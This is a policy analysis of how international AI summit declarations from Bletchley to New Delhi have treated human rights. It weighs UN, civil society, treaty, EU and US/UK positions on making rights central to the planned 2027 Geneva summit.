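# Should international AI summit outcomes center human rights commitments?

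## What the summit declarations have said about human rights

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and they are due to meet in Geneva in June 2027. The UK called the first meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Later hosts chose their own themes, so the name changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Companies, researchers and civil society organisations attend alongside ministers and heads of government, but only governments and a few international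 bodies, such as the European Union, endorse the joint text, called the summit declaration.

Summit declarations are not legally binding. States that want to take on a legal duty usually conclude a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which they sign to show that they intend to join and then ratify. States do not ratify summit declarations, and none of the texts sets up a court or committee to hear complaints. When EU member states endorsed the Paris text, the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) listed the vote as approval of an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument. Human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them whether or not a summit mentions them, so a declaration cannot create or remove those duties. Governments use declarations to state their shared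 priorities, and critics can later quote those statements back at them.

### Four strengths of wording

"Centering" human rights could mean several things, and much of the disagreement about the summits is hard to follow without distinguishing them. The weakest wording only mentions human rights in a list of good things, and removing them from the list wouldn't change what anyone has agreed to do. Governments go further when they make human rights a founding principle, meaning that AI policy should be based on them and its other aims judged against them.

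A declaration can instead refer to existing legal duties by naming international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that already oblige states to respect and protect human rights. This points to definitions and institutions outside the summit. The strongest wording is a specific commitment with follow-up, in which signatories promise a definite act and agree who will check it and when. For example, every signatory could promise to assess how its police forces' AI systems affect people's rights and to publish the results before the next summit. No summit declaration so far contains a commitment of this kind.

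These strengths can't be ranked perfectly, because a founding principle can cover the whole text without committing governments to anything specific, while a legal reference can be firm but apply to only one narrow subject. By a modest definition, governments center human rights when they adopt them as the founding principle of the whole text, but a more demanding definition requires a specific commitment with follow-up.

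### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions human rights three times, once in each of its first three paragraphs. In the first, the governments welcome the international community's existing efforts, including those "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms". In the second, they look forward to using AI in health, education, science and clean energy, in part "to realise the enjoyment of human rights". Only the third mention concerns harm. The governments write that AI poses significant risks in daily life, including in areas where it is already used, such as housing, employment and justice, and they welcome the recognition that human rights need protection. Human rights come first in a long list of issues that includes transparency, fairness, accountability, bias and data protection, and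 the governments affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them all.

The fourth paragraph turns to frontier AI and the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the word "rights" does not appear again. The governments set out anything resembling a work plan only after this point. Their agenda has two parts, a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies based on those risks, and they resolve to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They make no such plan for human rights. The declaration's three mentions of human rights are made in passing, though the one about harm has some weight because the governments called the matter urgent. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, including the United States, the UK, China and India, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

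The Seoul summit produced three texts in two days, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published all three with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", together with fundamental freedoms and privacy. "Passing mention" is the fairer grade for this phrase, though a generous reader could call it a principle, because it is one item in a sentence that also covers digital divides, human well-being and the UN's development goals, and nothing later in the text depends on it. No other summit declaration contains the words "democratic values". The declaration also had the fewest endorsers in the series: the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. An annex on cooperation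 in AI safety science does not mention rights.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries, now including India, and a representative of the EU agreed a longer statement that mentions human rights twice. One mention is in a hope that AI will benefit everyone, "especially in protecting human rights and fundamental freedoms". The other is the first reference in the series to existing legal duties. It appears in a passage on frontier models that might help someone build chemical or biological weapons. There the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, and gave as examples the two weapons conventions, a Security Council resolution and "international human rights law, in accordance with each state's obligations". The language is firm, but it applies to a narrow subject and only to duties that each state already has. Still, the ministers included human rights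 law in the discussion of frontier risk, whereas the Bletchley governments had kept the two apart.

The same ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They set no comparable task or date for human rights.

### Paris

Diplo's *AI Summit in Geneva* describes the Paris summit as a turn from security and risks to the economic and social side of AI. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers reported that they had involved more than 700 stakeholders in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. They wrote that people around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. They wanted to make the public interest central to AI development and promised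 to showcase 50 projects that served the UN's development goals. They also wanted to demystify AI, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". The remark was about public understanding, but it also seems to distance the summit from Bletchley's talk of catastrophe.

The turn gave human rights a more prominent place. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories credit the summit with an open approach, inclusive of many groups, that will let AI become "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Human rights come first in the list, and no earlier declaration had described them as a basis for AI. This is the closest the series comes to a founding principle. However, the signatories only predict that the approach will make such AI possible, and do not commit to basing AI on human rights.

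In a later paragraph, the Paris signatories underline the need for "a global reflection" that covers, among other things, respect for international law, "including humanitarian law and human rights law", and the protection of human rights. This passage applies to AI in general, whereas the Seoul ministers raised human rights law only in connection with weapons. Its wording is weaker, however, because the Paris signatories called for reflection on respecting the law, while the Seoul ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with it.

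Between those two passages, the governments list six priorities, and human rights are not among them. One priority repeats much of the earlier list (AI should be "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy") but leaves out "human rights based". The concrete results are a platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. Some of this work may well advance people's rights in practice, since the platform is meant to support openness and audits of AI systems. But the signatories did not present it that way, and they promised no measure specifically to protect human rights.

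Between the first summit and Paris, the declarations' coverage of safety shrank more than their coverage of human rights grew. Safety was the purpose of the first summit, but the Paris declaration has one short paragraph on it, near the end. The signatories commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and continue work on transparency. The declaration doesn't mention thresholds for severe risks, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to make progress on before Paris.

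Counts of the signatories differ. The Canadian list has 58 states, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 63 signatories, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. The differences do not involve the main powers. China and India endorsed the text, while the United States and the UK did not. The UK objected that the text offered too little on global governance.

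### New Delhi

The declaration of February 2026 does not mention human rights, and the word "rights" appears nowhere in the official text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The governments organised it around seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. It refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws" where earlier declarations invoked international law.

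The word "safety" is missing as well. In a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They do not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. They are also cautious about commitments of any kind. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages, and the governments merely "take note" of most of the summit's products.

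The declaration already lacked any mention of rights nine days before governments endorsed it. On 10 February, the Council of the European Union circulated a draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to member states' delegates. It matches the final version apart from small corrections of language and a blank where the endorsers' names would go. The draft is labelled "revised" in its cover note, so at least one earlier version existed, but it is unclear whether that version named human rights or who might have objected. EU governments had also approved the Paris text four days before that summit opened, so anyone who wants to change a declaration's wording has to do so before the leaders arrive.

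The final list of endorsers for India's summit declaration has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States and the UK rejoined the endorsers, who also include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar.

| Text | Wording on human rights | Strength | US | UK | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Three mentions, all before the frontier-risk agenda | Passing mention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
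| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | One mention, beside democratic values and the rule of law | Passing mention | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | International human rights law, in a passage on weapons; AI's potential to protect human rights | Existing legal duties (narrow); passing mention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | AI to be "human rights based"; reflection on respect for human rights law | Founding principle (loosely worded); existing legal duties | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
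| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Geneva 2027

Human rights were part of Switzerland's plans for its summit from the start. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council announced those plans in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) and said a summit would be a chance to highlight "the importance of international law and fundamental rights" in developing and using AI. Swiss officials were still using the phrase a year later, as ThePrint reported in *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026).

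In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, went further when he spoke at a UN meeting in Geneva for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of some 40 governments that Switzerland chaired that year. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he called for AI firmly anchored in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. When discussing Switzerland's own summit, he instead emphasized letting every country take part, including developing ones. He also spoke of connecting rule-making with science and practical uses, and of governance that works in operation.

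The official plan followed on 12 August. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The wording mentioned safety again but no longer mentioned fundamental rights. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), says the framework can accommodate new developments and invites governments, companies, researchers and civil society to consultations before the summit. Nothing in the theme prevents Switzerland from later proposing rights language for a declaration.

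Since August, Swiss politicians have talked mostly about subjects other than human rights. In September, Rösti told a business audience that the main aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, as Netzwoche reported in *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Rösti's points under "trust" included international cooperation on regulatory questions that no country can answer alone. In late November, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, used the column *Parldigi direkt* to ask for more than a group photograph. Andrey wants Geneva to lay an international basis for handling extreme risks, comparable to the rules for nuclear energy and systemically important banks, and to build independent capacity for testing models. The column does not mention human rights.

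## The case for putting human rights at the center

People who want summit texts built on human rights argue that states already owe human rights duties under treaties they have ratified. Police forces, welfare offices and private employers now use AI in ways that affect the rights those treaties protect. Supporters say that when governments leave human rights out of a global text on AI, they suggest that these duties are optional for AI. They therefore want summit texts to restate the duties and add verifiable commitments.

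States do have human rights duties, though these vary from state to state. China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers privacy, fair trials and peaceful assembly. The United States has done the same with the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. A summit text that invoked "human rights law" would therefore refer to a somewhat different set of duties for each signatory, which is probably why the ministers in Seoul added "in accordance with each state's obligations".

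Court rulings are the best evidence that human rights duties already apply to AI. SyRI, a Dutch system, pooled citizens' data to flag likely welfare fraud. In February 2020 a district court in The Hague held that the legislation behind it breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of Nikolay Glukhin. Police had used facial recognition to trace him after he held a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro.

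Neither court needed a summit declaration to reach its judgment, so it is fair to ask what restating the duties would add. The answer depends on the claim that silence makes the duties look optional. Silence does not change them legally, but the claim is more plausible politically. The New Delhi governments wrote of respecting "national laws" where earlier signatories had invoked international law, and an official defending a surveillance system at home could quote that wording. Still, advocates mostly assert that silence has this effect and rarely document it.

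### The UN's version

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights set out the legal part of the case in a report published on 18 June 2026. The report's central concept is human rights due diligence, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. Companies know the term from the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say a business should look for harms it may cause, prevent or reduce them, and account for what it did. Juan García Salamanca, who analysed the report for the University of Valladolid, stresses that the UN office also treats due diligence as an obligation of states, deeply rooted in general international law. States must carry it out continuously throughout an AI system's development and use, especially in policing, welfare, migration and military applications, according to the CADE Project's *UN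 rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

On this view, a government that buys software to detect welfare fraud must examine how it could affect claimants before signing the contract and keep doing so afterwards. A summit commitment would add a deadline and an audience to this existing duty. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights addressed similar issues in a 2025 report on governments and businesses that buy and deploy AI without developing it. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the group's experts also wanted red lines against real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing.

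In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, extended the argument to frontier AI. He told the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In the same speech, he called for independent verification of AI safety and asked governments that host AI companies, or belong to their supply chains, to agree on common limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

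In an open letter that followed on 14 September, Türk asked states and developers to govern frontier models through multilateral forums, "grounded in international human rights law", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Türk wrote that the states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to hold them accountable. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) lists the measures Türk wanted from them: compulsory reports of serious incidents, verification of what AI systems can do, and mandatory human rights due diligence. Türk also argued that governments should judge AI's risks and its governance primarily by their effect on human rights.

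Türk counts the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security among those under threat, so the test covers both a model that escapes human control and a biased benefits system. That breadth helps bring frontier risk and everyday harm into one framework. But it also makes the test less useful to summit negotiators, who cannot use the principle alone to decide which harms to tackle first when nearly every serious harm counts as a rights harm. Türk's three measures are more useful to them because governments could copy each one into a declaration as a specific commitment.

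Three weeks later, on 6 October, the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution titled "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights". In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, written for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) calls it the Council's first resolution to focus specifically on AI's impact on human rights. According to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026), the Council adopted the text by consensus, and Bangladesh led a core group that also included Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. Bangladesh's mission in Geneva described the approach as balanced and centered on human rights, with room for AI's potential in development and innovation.

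Much of the resolution concerns who benefits from AI. Velez reports that its sponsors insisted that technical capacity should not stay in the hands of a few actors. In the International Service for Human Rights' *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed the Council's recognition that AI affects economic, social and cultural rights and can damage the environment. They also noted that it had acknowledged that adoption has been uneven and the resulting wealth highly concentrated. But they found too little on surveillance and on the freedoms of assembly and association, and wanted stronger language on the harm to historically marginalised groups. These gaps are serious because in surveillance the state itself is most often the one using AI against people's rights.

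Several governments outside the West wrote the resolution, and the Council adopted it by consensus. China and India both held seats in 2026, and neither forced a vote, though eight months earlier both had endorsed the New Delhi summit text, which does not mention human rights. The adoption is limited evidence of what governments would accept at a summit. Consensus means only that no member objected strongly enough to call a vote, and governments expect rights language from a body that exists to discuss rights. The United States had also stopped taking part in the Council in 2025. Even so, the adoption counts against the claim that governments outside the West will never accept a text about AI and human rights.

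### From the 2023 open letter to New Delhi

On 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, as part of a campaign over the summits. Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which brings together 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

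The letter's signatories wrote that the government had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and had involved civil society only selectively. They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculative "existential risks" from frontier systems, built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. The letter, which the TUC published in full, emphasises harms that people already suffer: employers fire workers by algorithm, lenders profile applicants by identity or postcode, and police use biometric surveillance and "discredited predictive policing". Abby Burke added, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, that British government bodies were exposing citizens to automated error and bias "on a massive scale".

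The letter's signatories asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to AI harms, at the summit and in the work that followed. They also argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Although rights groups were among the signatories, their demand was about participation. The letter never uses the words "human rights" and requests no particular wording in the declaration.

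After governments published the Bletchley Declaration, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam of Amnesty International welcomed its references to rights but called them "lip service", because it did not mention governments' obligations under existing human rights law. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, they also wrote that no human rights groups had attended the summit and that the few civil society guests came mostly from British think tanks and universities. They wanted the UK's new AI Safety Institute to measure models' effects on human rights in addition to its planned technical evaluations.

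In Seoul six months later, ministers did name international human rights law, but only in a passage about weapons, which did little for people wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm. The Paris organisers consulted far more widely than the British had, and their declaration put "human rights based" first in its description of good AI. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, nevertheless called the language "weak and generic" in *AI Summit* (2025). It argued that speakers in Paris had concentrated on private companies' AI and neglected its use by public bodies in welfare, migration and law enforcement, where some of the most serious risks arise. It also complained that financial barriers and opaque invitation processes still kept civil society groups out.

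ARTICLE 19 also made a case that does not depend on legal duty. It argued that building human rights into AI governance would make the technology more robust and more widely accepted, and would spare companies and governments legal costs and reputational damage. This argument might persuade a finance minister more than a treaty citation would, but ARTICLE 19 gave no figures to support it.

By the New Delhi summit, critics had shifted their focus from wording to legal force. In Amnesty International's *Global/India*, Erika Guevara Rosas called the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and asked states to ban outright technologies that are incompatible with human rights. Amnesty could cite its own research in India, the host country. In 2021 it investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the capital of Telangana state, and in 2024 it documented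 how an automated system in the state excluded thousands of people from support with food, income and housing.

In *India AI Summit* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) found that the programme's more than 500 sessions included little or nothing about exclusion from welfare, job losses, or the poorly paid workers who label data and moderate content. Speakers who discussed "responsible AI" expressed general aspirations without turning them into obligations to assess harm, provide a remedy or submit to independent oversight. IHRB did welcome one practical product of that week, the OECD's guidance on due diligence for responsible AI.

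IHRB hopes that the Geneva summit will bring in human rights and labour expertise from UN bodies based in the city. Amnesty's criticism, by contrast, is an argument for binding law instead of summits. Anyone who fully accepts Amnesty's judgement has little reason to fight over a declaration's wording, so the case for rights-centered summit texts depends on IHRB's more hopeful view that a voluntary text can prepare the way for firmer duties.

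### What the unions want

Unions signed the 2023 letter alongside the rights groups, but they also have demands of their own. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, called the exclusion of workers from Bletchley "shameful" and said they needed to be at the table "from day one". Unions care most about having a say in the workplace, and in April 2024 the TUC published a draft law on AI and employment that would give them one. Employers would have to assess the risks of high-risk AI and consult workers and their unions before using it to make decisions about staff. Workers could ask for a human to review such a decision. Unions would gain access to the data that employers collect on their members, which they could use in collective bargaining. Employers could not use emotion recognition to workers' detriment.

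Workplace monitoring is a large part of the complaint. IHRB describes gig workers managed by an algorithm that assigns their tasks, monitors them and may suddenly "deactivate" them. It also reports calls to ban exploitative algorithmic wage-setting.

Unions can fairly present these demands as human rights demands, since international law protects the rights to join a union and bargain collectively. But a general mention of human rights would do little for unions, because a shop steward could not use it to challenge an employer who has just installed tracking software, as they could with a duty to consult.

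The Paris declaration has more on work than any other text in the series. Its signatories agreed to the observatories on AI and jobs, and wanted to use AI to foster "quality and working conditions and social dialogue". Social dialogue means negotiation and consultation among unions, employers and governments. The unions ask instead for a dialogue that decides how employers may use AI, but the signatories promised nothing on bargaining, prior consultation or surveillance at work.

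### A treaty as the model

Advocates who want more than wording can point to the Framework Convention, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024, four days before leaders met in Seoul. The 46 members of the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They accept seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. If an automated system cuts off a family's housing benefit, for example, the state must make sure that records of the system exist, that the family can get enough information to contest the decision,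 and that an authority will hear their complaint. Parties must also repeatedly assess risks to human rights, reduce them, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Within two years of joining, they report on what they have done, and a conference of the parties reviews how the treaty is working. These reports and reviews provide the follow-up that every summit declaration has lacked, although the convention creates no court.

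Each party to the convention must apply it to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the choices declared so far. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, Ukraine has opted for other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its 2024 AI Act. No other signatory has yet declared a choice.

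During the treaty negotiations in 2023, Nolan and Maryam warned in PoliticsHome that the UK and the United States were pushing to leave out the private sector and to open "dangerous loopholes for national security". The final text is slightly stronger than they feared because it covers companies. But parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defense entirely. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who took part in the drafting, told Reuters in 2024 that the principles were too broad and too full of caveats to enforce with confidence, and criticised the lighter treatment of companies as a double standard.

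The Council of Europe replied that states with very different legal systems needed a choice of methods. Governments that take the alternative route must still meet their international human rights obligations, and so must security agencies that rely on the exemption. This is a reasonable defense of the private-sector clause, because a state that does nothing about companies would be in breach. It is a weaker defense of the national security exemption, because security agencies run some of the most intrusive surveillance, and for them the clause mostly refers back to general human rights law that applied before the convention.

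The treaty is not yet in force, although some web pages wrongly state that it took effect in 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. The treaty therefore needs four more, and at least three must come from Council of Europe members because the EU is not one. No EU country has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from the 15 members that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine, the UK and Switzerland. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified.

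The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so the last required ratification would have to arrive by the end of February 2027 for the treaty to be in force when the Geneva summit meets in June. That looks unlikely. A more realistic aim would be for signatories to promise at the summit to ratify by a certain date. Switzerland, which signed in March 2025, could set an example as host.

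### The European Union's position

The EU is the most powerful supporter of this approach, and its model is the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, including many in policing, migration, hiring and access to benefits. Its stated purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting fundamental rights. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented the unfinished law to the other leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023 and urged them to adopt common testing standards and require reports of serious incidents.

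Traces of the EU's approach appear in the declarations. The signatories at Bletchley and Paris called for AI that is "human-centric" and "trustworthy", as the EU's AI Act does, and those at Bletchley accepted that countries might classify AI by risk, as the Act also does. The EU may not have been the source of this wording, because the OECD's 2019 AI principles had already spread similar language. The EU's influence also has clear limits, since it endorsed the New Delhi text without getting human rights into it.

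Opponents can easily reply by pointing to the EU's own record. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main group of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. IHRB had complained in February that the Act was "being delayed and weakened" under pressure from large technology companies. The Commission defended the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025.

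The postponement also affects the treaty. When the EU ratified the Framework Convention in May, it declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Ten weeks later it put off the part of the Act that covers AI used to dismiss workers and score their credit, two of the harms described in the 2023 letter to Sunak. European negotiators can still ask other governments in Geneva to commit to human rights, but they will be asking for duties that the EU has deferred at home until at least six months after the summit.

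## Governments that object or put other aims first

No government is on record as refusing to endorse a summit declaration because it mentioned human rights. Governments that resist rights-centered texts object to international regulation, to outsiders judging how they govern, or to giving access to AI too low a priority. These objections need different answers. For example, a government that mainly dislikes oversight may be willing to endorse a sentence about human rights if no one monitors whether it complies.

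### The United States

Under President Biden, American diplomats did much to write human rights into international texts on AI. They led work on the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which passed without a vote on 21 March. UN News (2024) reported that more than 120 other states backed it, and GZERO Media counted China and Russia among them. The resolution asked governments to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". It is not binding, but no summit declaration has asked governments to stop using any AI system. In ARTICLE 19's *AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, civil society groups singled out the request for praise, partly because it addressed other stakeholders as well as states.

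The administration endorsed the Seoul leaders' text in May, which paired human rights with democratic values. On 5 September 2024 it signed the Framework Convention in Vilnius. The Council of Europe listed the United States among the first ten signatories, along with the UK, Israel and the EU. The U.S. Department of State (2024) welcomed the treaty as "a shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments". Amnesty staff had accused American and British negotiators of trying to keep private companies out of the treaty. That accusation and the words "by governments" suggest that, even at its most supportive, Washington was thinking more about state conduct than about the conduct of American firms. In remarks on the Freedom Online Coalition a few weeks later, the U.S. Department of State presented the resolution and the treaty as parts of one effort to shape the rules for AI.

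Vice President JD Vance announced a different policy in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office. Vance had not come to talk about AI safety, he told the other leaders, but about "AI opportunity". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
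- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free from "ideological bias", and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
- The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path", with AI making workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance spent much of the speech on regulation, and he named two EU laws. He complained that the Digital Services Act makes American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, for legal costs so high that some small firms block European users. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He still wanted "international regulatory regimes", but ones that help people create AI and do not strangle it.

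Vance did not use the phrase "human rights" in the speech, but he made a rights claim when he promised that American AI would never restrict "our citizens' right to free speech". He also condemned foreign adversaries for using AI to watch and censor people. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States ratified in 1992, protects both free expression and privacy. Rights groups could accept much of what Vance said, but they disagree with him about who holds the right and who enforces it, since he spoke of American citizens and asked for no common standard. The two EU laws he attacked also list protecting fundamental rights among their purposes, so what he described as a burden on business is, for Europeans, partly a way of enforcing rights.

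Vance's examples of ideological bias were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. An inaccurate picture does a different kind of harm from a police force's mistaken match, and Vance did not address the latter kind. He guaranteed American workers "a seat at the table" in major policy decisions, which was close to what British unions and rights groups had demanded in 2023, but he offered nothing like the duty to consult staff that the TUC had drafted. On competition, *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, replied that anyone who takes market fairness seriously must ask whether a few powerful companies should dominate AI at all. Vance had once called for breaking up Google, but the institute doubted that the new administration would act on the idea.

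The speech does not explain why the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. The usual explanation, given in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, is that Washington reportedly disliked the text's heavy emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. Human rights are not among those reported objections. The phrase "human rights based" may still have counted against the text, because it appears in the same sentence as the praise for an inclusive approach, but there is little evidence that it kept the United States from signing. The host government also emphasized other aims. CSIS noted that President Macron illustrated the European model of AI with intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out fundamental rights.

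A year later in New Delhi, the American position on global rules had hardened. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI policy must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people" and so must be local. He said a country gains control of its future by quickly adopting the best available technology, and that international bureaucracies would slow it down. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and warned that controls introduced in the name of safety make tyranny more likely. He listed preventing censorship and protecting children and workers among the aims of American legislation, but he did not mention human rights either.

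The United States nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from its "voluntary" and "non-binding" wording that Washington may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but it probably also helped that the declaration never uses "diversity" or "inclusive" and treats AI's environmental impact largely as a matter of energy efficiency. The administration is more willing to invoke rights at home. Brookings cites April 2025 guidance directing federal agencies to use AI "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

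Rights advocates answer that voluntary texts are part of the problem. Amnesty International complained in *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) that states had promoted "soft governance instruments" through which governments and industry deepen their alliances, while the gap between what states do for people and what companies can do to them keeps growing. Domestic safeguards do not fully meet this complaint, because American guidance for federal agencies does not protect people in another country whose government buys an American system and uses it badly.

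### The United Kingdom

British policy is harder to characterize, because the reasons ministers gave for one decision do not fit the next. In 2024 the UK government told the UN that human rights are "the bedrock of our digital future", a phrase it borrowed from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency. It wanted human rights to be central to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology that governments adopted that September. The UK also signed the Framework Convention that month, less than a year after hosting the Bletchley summit.

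Five months later, the same government refused to sign the Paris declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government statement that it "agreed with much of" the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Neither objection concerns human rights. Both have some merit, since the governments at the Paris summit said little about who should regulate AI or how, and the British had built their own policy around the security risks of frontier models. Some people who care mainly about those risks were harsher. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the text, which it considered vague and unambitious.

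Critics suspected that the British government had really refused to sign in order to follow Washington. Downing Street denied this and pointed to the national interest. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal and the chance to keep working closely with American partners. The government also signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

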